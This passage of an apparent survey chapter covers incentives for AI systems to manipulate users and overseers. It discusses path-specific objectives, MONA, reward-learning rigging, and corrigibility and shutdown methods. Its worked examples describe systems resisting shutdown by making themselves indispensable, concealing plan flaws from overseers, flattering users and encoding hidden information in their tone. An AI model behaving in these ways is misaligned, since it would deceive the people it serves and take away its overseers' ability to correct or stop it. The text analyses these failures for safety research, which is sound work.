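The system maximizes $E_π[U_{Z_{\bar{d}}}]$ instead of $E_π[U]$. This is the nested counterfactual from the incentive test, now used as the training objective. Since Z has the same values in the calculation whatever the system decides, the system can't gain by changing it. The estimate of Z must not depend on the system's decision even indirectly, for example through an ordinary state that the decision affects, because the decision could then affect utility through Z again.

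In the two-post example, Z is the user's opinions and the default is the neutral post. The recalculated totals are 1.0 and 0.9, as shown in the last column of the table.

Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate the natural distribution, and they tried each in a simulated recommender:

| Method | How the delicate state develops | When it is suitable | Version in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
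| Policy baseline | As it would under a trusted default policy | The designers can simulate the whole system | Random recommendations |
| State baseline | By a rule the designers supply | They know how the state tends to change | Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more favoured |
| Fixed state | It stays the same | They can record it and expect little change | Users keep their starting preferences |

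The redesign with predicted clicks is an example of the fixed state. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three, but it requires choosing a default policy, which raises the same problems as choosing a counterfactual human.

Like other nested counterfactuals, the recalculated reward can't be measured directly in any one person. For effects that take more than one step, even averages from experiments are not enough, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions about how the variables behave.

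#### A person on the path

In the first test of the method, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long way and 10 for taking the short way, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

An ordinary agent barges the person out of the way and gets a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it gains nothing by barging and takes the long way for a reward of 1. This lower score is deliberate, because the reward leaves out a penalty of 11 that the researchers would have wanted for barging. With that penalty subtracted, the ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent still scores 1.

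In a variant, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time and sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short way, because the person is already in the river, and earns 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after the penalty. The objective therefore lets a system respond to changes in the delicate state but gives it no reason to cause them. A recommender with this objective could follow a user's new interest in chess without having a reason to create it.

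### Influence as a side effect

The agent can still change the delicate state if the action that changes it earns reward in some other way. Suppose users click the polarizing post 60% of the time instead of 40%. With the path blocked, that post is worth 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, compared with 1.0 for the neutral one. The recommender shows the polarizing post to get the first click, and the user becomes polarized as before.

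The effect can also build up. Farquhar and colleagues' general method estimates the natural distribution from the user's current state, so after the second post, the user's polarized state becomes the new starting point. The designers could keep using the original state, but the system would then ignore changes that users made for their own reasons.

Armstrong and Gorman object that removing an incentive in this way does not protect the variable. Their main example is a mobile game that chooses each new player's opponent and earns money when players buy weapons. Two of the weapons, a longsword and a flashy, expensive mace, are equally useful. If the game matches a beginner with a strong opponent who has the mace, the beginner loses, blames the mace and buys one. The designers therefore block the path through the player's ranking of the weapons.

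But the beginner also learns from the match how to use whichever weapon the opponent has. To calculate its new reward, the game has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned about maces but still ranked the two weapons equally. Its data include no such player, because the two changes always happen together. The data therefore fit both a model in which the change in ranking causes the purchase and one in which the knowledge does. Blocking the path works as intended with the first model, but with the second, the game still predicts a mace sale and keeps choosing the same opponent.

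Rare exceptions in the data might not help. A player who watched the mace win and didn't change their ranking might be an artist who buys weapons for their looks, and the game would then base its treatment of everyone on this artist.

The incentive researchers agreed that a system may still influence a variable as a side effect when it has no incentive to control it, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They argued that the concept captures whether controlling the variable can be a subgoal, and they had already renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. The critics answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

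The reply addresses the polarizing post that earns 0.6, where the calculation is correct and the harm is incidental. It doesn't address the mace, where the system's causal model is wrong and the blocked path doesn't carry the influence it was supposed to. Designers could also block the path through knowledge, and then through anything else that changes with the ranking. According to another comment in the same discussion, each additional block makes the system worse at earning money, and choosing opponents at random would achieve the same end more simply.

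#### Stability

To guard against side effects, Farquhar and colleagues also require the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under pressure in the right places but survives clumsy handling. Political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But if the posts that someone finds most interesting also happen to radicalize them, a recommender could do harm just by accurately predicting their interests. One such case is enough to show that a state is unstable, but proving that a state is stable is much harder.

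Their simulated recommender shows what happens without stability. It has ten types of user and ten topics, and users become more interested in whatever topic they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful, which favours those that make users more predictable. The researchers calculated each recommender's success with users' preferences set to their natural values. On average over 100 runs, all three versions of the natural distribution slowed the change in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time.

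Preferences still drifted, and drifted somewhat even when recommendations were completely random. An accurate recommender increases the drift because it keeps showing people the topics they already like. An earlier method, which moves recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it by making the recommenders more accurate. The researchers don't claim that less drift was better for the users, since they had no account of what good preferences would be. They also didn't mark users' loyalty to the platform as delicate, because they thought it fine to earn loyalty through good service, though someone worried about compulsive use might well have done so.

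### Blocking too much

The calculation treats every influence through the delicate state alike. If the first post in the example were an introduction to chess that made people enjoy the second post more, the numbers could be the same, and the system would have no reason to show the introduction.

In the running example with comedy, drama and addictive content, the problem is worse, because the system earns its reward only through the user's response, H. If the designers mark H as delicate and use comedy as the default, every policy earns 0.45, so the system has nothing to learn from. The designers would have to divide H into parts, such as interest and compulsion, and block only the second. That requires the same judgement about the user that the method was supposed to avoid.

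Sahbane and colleagues found this in an experiment with two games. In the first, a signalling game between a defender and an attacker, removing the path from the defender's decision to the attacker's produced an honest defender. In the second, one player knows a number and sends a report to another, who bets on the number. The sender usually earns most from a correct bet, but 10% of the time it would gain more from a particular wrong one. Because the sender can earn reward only by influencing the bet, removing the path from its report to the bet made all its policies equally good, and it learned nothing.

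*Shielding*, which tests policies instead of blocking paths, worked better. Training starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it only with a better one that passes a test for deception. This produced honest senders in the second game as well. But the test examines every possible setting, which is feasible only in very small games, and someone has to supply the first safe policy.

### Learning a goal without steering it

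Some systems learn what to aim for by asking people. If such a system acts while it is learning, it could steer the answers towards a goal that is easier to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit this.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the environment that the system can discover but not change. Let R be a possible reward function, μ a possible environment and *h* the history of the system's actions and observations. There must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that, for every history,

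$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{μ} P(R \mid μ)\,P(μ \mid h)$$

The system's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but not which goal belongs to which environment. A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same under every policy. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, and being a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor's.

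- If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is independently equally likely to give either answer, the chance of each goal is 50% whichever parent the child asks. The process is unriggable, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still determines the goal.
- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. The process is riggable.

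An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program's goal is to make that side win. Before the toss, it can have the two goals swapped, so that its goal becomes a win for the other side. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the program would choose the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

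The remedy is again a counterfactual: designers choose a default policy and define the system's goal as whatever the learning process would have produced under that policy. For example, if the goal is whatever someone will write on a piece of paper in an hour, the system can gain by writing the note itself. If the goal is instead what the person *would* have written had nobody turned the system on, forging the note doesn't help.

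Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the agent could visit either parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. When both parents would have said "doctor", an ordinary learner avoided asking them. It stayed undecided between the two goals and collected the money, which it valued at 4.9. It earned −0.1 when scored by the goal its parents would have given it, while the counterfactual learner earned 0.9.

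When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary learner asked the father, who was closer, and scored 2.45. The counterfactual learner asked the mother and scored 5.0. But the mother's answer counted as correct only because the researchers had made asking her the default policy. If the default had been to ask the father, the ordinary learner would have been right.

The guarantee also depends on designers defining "asking" and "parent" in advance, precisely enough for the system to use. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The guarantee covers only the system's goal, so the system would still have a reason to change a parent's mind about something else if that helped achieve the goal.

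### Use with language models

The closest equivalent for language models leaves later rewards out of training instead of recalculating them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train each step of a task only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. They prove that the model then has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, and they describe Everitt and colleagues' recommender as a special case. In the two-post example, the polarizing post would get no credit for the second click unless the overseer expected showing that post to be useful later.

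The researchers tested the method on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to accept the application. The researchers constructed the data so that knowing the nationality would improve the score. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decision.

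The benefit disappeared when the researchers based the approval on what happened next. They gave the rewritten application to a copy of the model that was no longer learning, and rewarded the first model according to the copy's decision. The first model learned to sway the copy through tone. To prevent this, the overseer has to judge whether a step seems sensible without seeing its result.

It may be hard to automate good approval that doesn't depend on results. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a simple grid game in which an agent can block a camera to score twice. In the original results, agents cheated this way in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and in none after MONA training with perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a trained classifier. The best version didn't cheat either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared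 with 99.9% for perfect approval. Heath's training runs were very short, which may explain much of the gap.

MONA also leaves the incentive to influence whoever rates the current step. A chatbot can earn approval in a single reply by telling users what they want to hear, so MONA does not prevent flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests this matters in practice. It tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 3,600 generated conversations in which a user might, for example, ask what to do or want a claim confirmed. The model sometimes favoured replies that could weaken the user's own judgement over available replies that would not, although the preference was not strong.

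*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) uses a counterfactual baseline for part of this problem. The method adjusts a model's answer using what the model would have reported without pressure from the user, while still letting real evidence change the answer. In the test cases, the same disagreement is presented as evidence or as mere pressure, depending on how reliable the source is supposed to be. The method blocks the user's influence on the model, not the model's influence on the user, but it could stop a chatbot from agreeing with a false belief just because the user holds it confidently.

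Ignoring a path can also create problems. A system that is indifferent to how it changes its evaluator has no reason to corrupt the evaluator's judgement or to keep it accurate. Developers often collect new human judgements of a language model's answers and use them to update the model that scores it. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) finds that, when this training is repeated, a language model that ignores its effect on the scoring model exploits that model's blind spots, so both models drift away from what people value. The paper proposes adding a penalty that accounts for the language model's influence on future scoring.

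## Protecting an overseer's decision to shut the system down

Changing a system's reward can weaken its incentive to influence people, but doesn't reliably prevent it from doing so. Designers therefore also want an overseer who can stop the system if it goes wrong. This safeguard works only if the system can't talk the overseer out of stopping it.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They require it to do at least four things:

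- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
- not attempt to manipulate or deceive them
- repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least report the fault
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems

The ban on manipulation exists because a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and keeps that goal. If it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, it has a reason to hide the mismatch. The website Arbital particularly emphasizes deception about features of a system that would lead its operators to modify it.

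Soares and colleagues object to the obvious remedy of adding a penalty for manipulation to the system's utility function. The system would still gain by changing its programmers' beliefs, so it would look for ways to do so that the penalty doesn't cover. They want a system that has no incentive to look for such loopholes.

However, they don't define manipulation. As a stand-in, their proofs use an action that sets back the system's normal goal but makes the programmers less likely to press the shutdown button. They acknowledge that some manipulative actions don't fit this description and that some innocent ones do. For example, a system might honestly reassure the programmers by taking extra trouble to make sure that a program it has written obeys shutdown commands.

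### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, represent the overseer's decision in a SCIM with two decisions by the system. It contains a causal path

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U$$

where other variables may lie between these five:

- $D_1$ is the system's first decision, which can affect what the human knows or asks for.
- H is the human's request. H = 0 means that they ask the system to shut down.
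- $D_2$ is the system's second decision, which includes how it responds to the request.
- S = 0 means that the system has shut down, along with any other agents it has created.
- U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. In earlier sections, U was usually the system's own reward.

Keeping $D_2$ and S separate allows for a system that tries to obey but can't, because it has already created programs that keep running. It also allows for a human who shuts the system down whatever it decides.

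Carey and Everitt call a policy *beneficial* if $E_π[U] \ge 0$. They define three conditions that together guarantee this, and call a policy that meets all three *shutdown instructable*.

*Obedience* means that the system shuts down whenever the human asks:

$$P_π(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)) = 1$$

The intervention extends the condition to requests that the human would never make. A system that talked every user out of requesting shutdown would never disobey a real request, but it might ignore one if a user made it. Carey and Everitt call a policy *weakly* shutdown instructable if it meets the other two conditions but obeys only the requests that people actually make.

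*Vigilance* is a condition on the human. Let $pa^H$ be the information the human has when making the request. The human is vigilant if

$$E_π[U \mid pa^H] < E_π[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H] \implies H = 0$$

A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever the system's actual policy has lower expected utility than shutting down, and may also request it when they don't need to. To *ensure* vigilance, the system must act so that the human is vigilant with probability 1.

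*Caution* means that shutting the system down does no harm on average:

$$E_π[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$$

Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose it takes over a city's electricity network and runs it badly. Letting it continue has a utility of −5 for the human, but switching it off would black out the city, for a utility of −10. A vigilant human therefore wouldn't ask for shutdown, and an obedient system would keep running.

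The proof that the three conditions are enough has four steps:

1. Take any situation where the policy has lower expected utility than shutdown, given what the human knows. A vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system complies, so the human gets the utility of shutdown.
2. In every other situation, the policy has at least the expected utility of shutdown.
3. Averaged over all situations, the policy is therefore at least as good as shutting down every time.
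4. By caution, shutting down every time has an expected utility of at least 0, so the policy does too.

The guarantee holds on average, so it doesn't rule out harm in a particular case, such as when the human had no way of knowing that something was wrong.

### A chatbot that reverses the request

Carey and Everitt illustrate the definitions with a chatbot that a user may or may not want to keep talking to. L is 1 if the user values the conversation and 0 if they don't, with equal probability. The chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the user (M = 1) or not (M = 0). The user's request, H, matches what they want if they aren't manipulated (H = L) and is reversed if they are (H = 1 − L). The chatbot then decides whether to continue (S = 1) or shut down (S = 0). Continuing is worth 1 to a user who values the conversation and −1 to one who doesn't, while shutting down is worth 0.

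A chatbot that doesn't manipulate and does what the user asks continues only with users who value the conversation. Its expected utility is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If a chatbot instead manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, the manipulation reverses the request and the disobedience reverses it again. This chatbot continues with the same users, so it also scores ½.

The two chatbots differ if the user's values change. Suppose the user now simply wants the chatbot to obey, which is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The last column gives the expected utility in that case:

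| Policy | Is the user vigilant? | Is the chatbot obedient? | Expected utility | If the user just wants obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | Yes | Yes | ½ | 1 |
| Manipulate and obey | No | Yes | −½ | 1 |
| Respect and invert | Yes | No | −½ | −1 |
| Manipulate and invert | Yes | No | ½ | −1 |
| Always shut down, without manipulating | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row shows that a user can be manipulated and still count as vigilant. The chatbot has reversed the user's request, so someone who wants to leave asks to continue. The chatbot shuts down anyway, so its policy is no worse than shutting down, and vigilance doesn't require the user to ask for shutdown. This policy fails the definition only because it is disobedient.

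Carey and Everitt use this policy to separate shutdown instructability from *shutdown alignment*, which requires the system to shut down whenever its policy would otherwise be worse than shutdown, whatever the human asks. Nearly the same proof shows that a cautious, shutdown-aligned policy is also beneficial. Shutdown alignment has the practical advantage of not requiring constant supervision, but it can leave the human with no control at all, as in the example of the manipulating chatbot.

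Every shutdown-instructable policy is also shutdown aligned. The reverse holds, in the weak sense, if the system is cautious, doesn't always shut down, makes a second decision that determines whether it shuts down, and remains uncertain enough about the human's values. The uncertainty condition means that if the human asks for shutdown, or isn't vigilant, the system can't rule out that shutdown is better. The manipulating chatbot violates this condition because it can work out exactly what the user wants from the reversed request.

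### If the human changes their mind

The researcher Alexander Turner proposed that people want corrigible systems because such systems don't get in their way, whatever they turn out to want. Carey and Everitt turn this idea, *non-obstruction*, into a counterfactual test:

1. Replace the function for U with another that represents different values.
2. Replace the function for H with one that describes what the human would then request.
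3. Keep the system's policy the same, and check whether $E_π[U] \ge E_π[U_{S=0}]$ in the altered model.

A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if it passes the check for every change in the set. The chatbot that manipulates and inverts fails the check for the user who just wants obedience, because −1 is less than 0.

Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that *preserves vigilance*. A change preserves vigilance if the human remains vigilant in every setting where they were vigilant before. The proof of one direction is the same as the first three steps above. For the other direction, suppose the policy might disobey some request. One can imagine a human who makes that request and for whom disobedience is so bad that the average falls below that of shutdown. If vigilance sometimes fails,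 one can imagine a human for whom those failures are just as bad.

The definition requires certainty because, for any exception, however rare, there are possible values under which it outweighs everything else. The theorem is less informative about manipulation, because it covers only changes after which the human is still vigilant. If someone came to enjoy the chatbot so much that they stopped paying attention to what it did, the theorem would guarantee nothing. Non-obstruction also doesn't require caution, so a system can pass the test by making itself indispensable.

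### Manipulation that the definition permits

Shutdown instructability is narrower than the ban on manipulation in Soares and colleagues' definition. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown-instructable system could still change someone's mood, their preferences, or their instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it did enough good to compensate. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. If the cure adds 10 units of value and the manipulation subtracts 3, continuing is worth 7, so a vigilant human has no need to stop the system. The system could even manipulate the human into being vigilant, for instance by frightening them into checking its work.

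They argue that the main danger with powerful systems is that the systems will avoid shutdown by threatening people, deceiving them or withholding information, and that a cautious system that ensures vigilance can't do this. The formula doesn't fully support that claim, because it evaluates the human's request based on the information the human has.

Suppose a system's plan has a 90% chance of being sound and worth 1, and a 10% chance of being flawed and worth −5. Shutdown is worth 0. The system can see the flaw but always reports that the plan is sound. Because the report never varies, it carries no information. The expected utility of continuing is therefore 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so a human who lets the system continue is vigilant. If the system is also obedient, it meets the whole definition even though it lies about every flaw that would have led to a shutdown. With honest reports,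 the human could have stopped the flawed plans, and the expected utility would have been 0.9.

If the flaw occurred in 30% of cases instead, continuing would be worth −0.8, and a vigilant human would have to request shutdown despite the report. An overseer who believed the report wouldn't, so the system would fail the definition. The system tells the same lie in both versions, but it fails the definition only when the average result of continuing is worse than shutdown.

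#### Behaviour instead of intent

Soares and colleagues require that a system not *attempt* to manipulate anyone, which would need a definition of intent. Carey and Everitt instead define shutdown instructability by the system's behaviour and its consequences. They consider this easier to test, because nobody has to look inside the system or assume that it maximizes utility. Their definition also covers a system that undermines its overseer's judgement by accident, which a definition based on intent would exclude.

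The advantage is partial. An evaluator can observe whether a system shuts down when someone asks, but to check vigilance they also need to know when the human *should* have asked. The condition must also hold with probability 1, which no finite number of tests can establish. If a system undermined its overseer's vigilance in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations would miss it about 90% of the time.

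Carey and Everitt also stress that shutdown instructability depends on both the system and the particular human using it. The same chatbot could be shutdown instructable with an expert who notices its mistakes but not with a beginner who misses them. A company that tests a system only with its own engineers therefore hasn't shown that it is safe for the public.

### What vigilance assumes about the overseer

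A human who always requests shutdown is vigilant, however little they understand. But the system is useful only if the human sometimes lets it continue, and whether they were right to do so depends on two things that a real overseer may not know.

The expectation in the formula is based on the system's actual policy, including what the system will do after the request. In the example with the hidden flaw, the system's policy is to report every plan as sound, but an overseer who has seen only a few reports might reasonably believe that they are honest.

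Vigilance also depends on the human's true utility function, U. A chatbot user might sincerely want to keep talking but regret it later. Whether they are vigilant when they let the chatbot continue depends on which of these attitudes U represents. The causal model can't determine that, just as it couldn't determine which version of a recommender's user to treat as the standard.

The definition therefore compares the real overseer's request with what a partly idealized human would request. This human has only the overseer's information about the case, but knows the system's policy, calculates the consequences correctly and knows what is good for them. A stricter definition could also give this human everything the system knows. It would then count the hidden flaw as a failure of vigilance in both versions of the example, and the system could ensure vigilance only by revealing the flaw or finding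 another way to make the real human ask for shutdown. But someone would have to decide how to present the system's knowledge to a person who might not understand it.

Carey and Everitt concede that the dependence on U is a serious problem. If designers knew the human's true utility function, they could build a system to maximize it, and instructions would be much less useful. Corrigibility is meant to protect people when designers get the utility function wrong, so a method that needs the correct one isn't a satisfactory solution. Carey and Everitt add that instructability could still help keep a system from obstructing people whose values change.

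Their reply is that the definition gives other methods a precise target. Several existing proposals might help an overseer to be vigilant without anyone writing down the overseer's values:

- AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan in front of the overseer.
- Designers could train the system to explain the consequences of its plans.
- Interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could help to detect lies.

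Designers could make a system more cautious by penalizing actions with large or irreversible effects. Even obedience is difficult to ensure, because someone has to define what counts as shutdown. Abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and switching off one that has passed its work to other agents might achieve nothing.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A doctor can aim for a patient's health without a complete definition of it, and a debate that exposed the hidden flaw would bring the overseer closer to vigilance. But without some estimate of U, nobody can measure how close the overseer is. Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases, and leave open whether "close enough" would be safe. Carey later identified the missing piece as a theory of how to ensure vigilance, especially how to give a system an incentive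 to tell its overseer everything they need to know.

### Training a system to accept shutdown

The simplest approach is to pay the system for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show that the size of the payment is critical. Suppose a system earns 10 if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. At a cost of 1 to its normal work, it can reassure them, which lowers the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 90%. Its expected utility is then:

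| Payment for shutting down | Do neither | Reassure the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the system manipulates its programmers into leaving it on. If the reward is too high, the system might do something harmful to make them press the shutdown button. A reward of 10 removes both incentives in this example, but the right amount changes whenever the system's prospects change.

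#### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference*, a technique developed by the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payment automatically. Let $U_N$ be the system's utility for its normal task and $U_S$ its utility for shutting down properly. After a first action *a*, the system receives $U_S$ plus a correction if someone presses the button:

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

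The system then expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't perform its normal task any worse just to make a press more or less likely. Until someone presses the button, it behaves as if it were certain that nobody would.

This causes two problems. First, the system doesn't prepare for shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. It wouldn't program the machines to stop when someone presses the shutdown button if doing so were even slightly inconvenient.

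Second, the system can gain by "managing the news". Suppose it will get a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. It could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given "not pressed" rises to 10. The correction gives the system the same amount after tails, so it would build the arm even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. By the same reasoning, if its programmers tended to shut it down after events it considered good news, it would have an incentive to change that tendency.

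*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests a related correction. The agent predicts the reward it would get for rejecting a shutdown signal. It receives that amount whether it accepts or rejects the signal, plus a bonus if it accepts. In one version of a grid test, agents trained this way accepted shutdown 89% of the time, compared with 9% for agents that simply received a large reward for accepting.

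#### Causal indifference

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, replaces the conditional expectations with interventions. The system maximizes

$$E_π[R^N \mid do(H = 1)] + E_π[R^S \mid do(H = 0)]$$

where $R^N$ is the reward for its task and $R^S$ is the reward for shutting down. It plans for both requests but ignores its own influence on which one arrives, so this is a kind of path-specific objective. The machinery now matters to it, because the second term covers a world where the request comes. The arm is useless, because setting the request by intervention reveals nothing about the coin.

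Both methods remove the instrumental control incentive on the request, but neither prevents the system from changing the request as a side effect. The following example is a simple version of a counterexample by Carey and Everitt, with different numbers. Suppose a chatbot earns slightly more reward by flattering users, but flattery keeps half of the users who want to leave from saying so. Under either method the chatbot flatters, because the method ignores flattery's effect on the request. If half of all users want to leave, and a conversation has utility 1 for a user who wants it and −4 for one who doesn't, the expected utility is 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.5. The chatbot obeys every request and has no incentive to prevent one, yet users would be better off if it always shut down, which has utility 0.

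#### Learning what the human wants

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) gives the system the goal of maximizing the human's utility, but the system has to learn what that utility is from what the human does. A request to shut down is then evidence that continuing would be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who developed the method, proved that such a system has an incentive to follow the human's instructions if those instructions are optimal.

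In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the system treats a shutdown request as evidence about what the human wants, so it may overrule the human if it has other evidence or thinks they have made a mistake. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result that private information can lead even a system that shares the human's goals to resist shutdown. CIRL also doesn't rule out manipulation if the system believes it can still work out what the human wants.

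Carey and Everitt give an example of how this can go wrong. A person is equally likely to want shutdown, task 1 or task 2. The system gets a small bonus for manipulating them, which shifts their answer by one place in the list, either forwards or backwards. If the system believes that the shift is forwards, it manipulates the person and decodes their answer on that basis. When the belief is correct, its expected utility is slightly above 2/3. When the shift is actually backwards, it always decodes the answer wrongly and gets about −2/3. A system that left the person alone and did what they asked would get 2/3 in either case. This safe policy gives up only the small bonus, but a CIRL system that relies on its own model of the human has no reason to choose it.

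#### Making vigilance a constraint

Carey and Everitt's own method is *constrained optimization*. The system maximizes any reward its designers choose, but only among policies that are obedient, cautious and certain to leave the human vigilant. If at least one policy meets these constraints, the method is guaranteed to return one that is shutdown instructable. This follows directly from the definition of shutdown instructability, so the hard part is calculating the constraints.

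| Method | What must be true | What it then guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Acting as if no shutdown request will come leaves the human vigilant and the system able to shut down; either request always remains possible; every policy is cautious | Weak shutdown instructability |
| Causal indifference | Ignoring its effect on the request leads the system to a cautious policy that keeps the human vigilant; some policy is obedient | Shutdown instructability |
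| CIRL | By its second decision, the system knows the human's values and everything the human has observed; it controls its own shutdown; the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily | Shutdown alignment |
| Constrained optimization | Someone can calculate whether each policy meets the three conditions; at least one policy does | Shutdown instructability |

The entries about vigilance are the important ones for manipulation. The two indifference methods assume that a system indifferent to whether the human requests shutdown will leave the human's judgement intact. The flattering chatbot shows that this does not always hold. CIRL assumes that the system understands the human well enough not to need their judgement. Constrained optimization makes neither assumption, but of these methods it most directly requires the human's utility function.

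### Replacing vigilance with truthfulness

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, criticizes the causal approach for relying on an explicit human utility function. His alternative gives the system five separate utilities, weighted so that a higher one always outweighs those below it:

1. Defer to the human by waiting for approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
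3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The system can act without permission, wait for approval or shut itself down. Because waiting has the highest priority, it waits even if it thinks the human is badly informed or irrational, whereas a CIRL system might not. Nayebi also proves that if designers can only approximate the five utilities, the probability of a failure grows at most in proportion to the system's learning and planning errors. This bound is more realistic than a condition that must hold with probability 1.

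The third utility takes the place of a ban on manipulation. The system scores +1 if every message it sends is true of the state of the world and its own observations, and −1 otherwise. This would prevent the false report about the flawed plan. But a system also scores +1 if it says nothing, or if it truthfully lists a plan's advantages and leaves out the flaw. If several true messages do equally well on the first four utilities, the fifth favours whichever one leads the human to approve the plan that scores best on the task. If the designers have specified the task badly, that could be the most misleading message. Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness with tests of factual accuracy, which wouldn't detect an omission.

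In this framework, the system's deference no longer depends on an idealized human, but its benefit to people still depends on a vigilant overseer. Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are independent, so a system can accept every correction and still do harm on average, or do good while resisting control. To show that his system benefits people, he assumes that the overseer is vigilant and then applies Carey and Everitt's theorem.

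#### Narrower and broader goals

Other recent work sets a different limit on a system's influence over its overseer. The philosopher Elliott Thornley requires that the system not try to prevent *or cause* the pressing of its shutdown button. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes his proposal to achieve this by building an agent with no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Unlike CIRL, this doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about its goal.

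*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) keeps only the first half of Thornley's requirement, that in specified circumstances the system must not try to prevent shutdown requests. It drops the ban on causing them, because a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage its own shutdown. It also leaves out Soares and colleagues' wider requirement of non-deception. These changes make the problem more manageable, but the word "try" brings back the question of intent, which Carey and Everitt avoided. The flattering chatbot would meet this requirement, since it silences some users without trying to.

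*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility a system's overriding goal. Designers would train the system to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it, instead of adding safeguards to some other task. This goal would give the system a reason to point out a flaw in its plan, which neither indifference nor literal truthfulness does. But the designers would need to distinguish an overseer who is in control from one the system has persuaded to feel in control.
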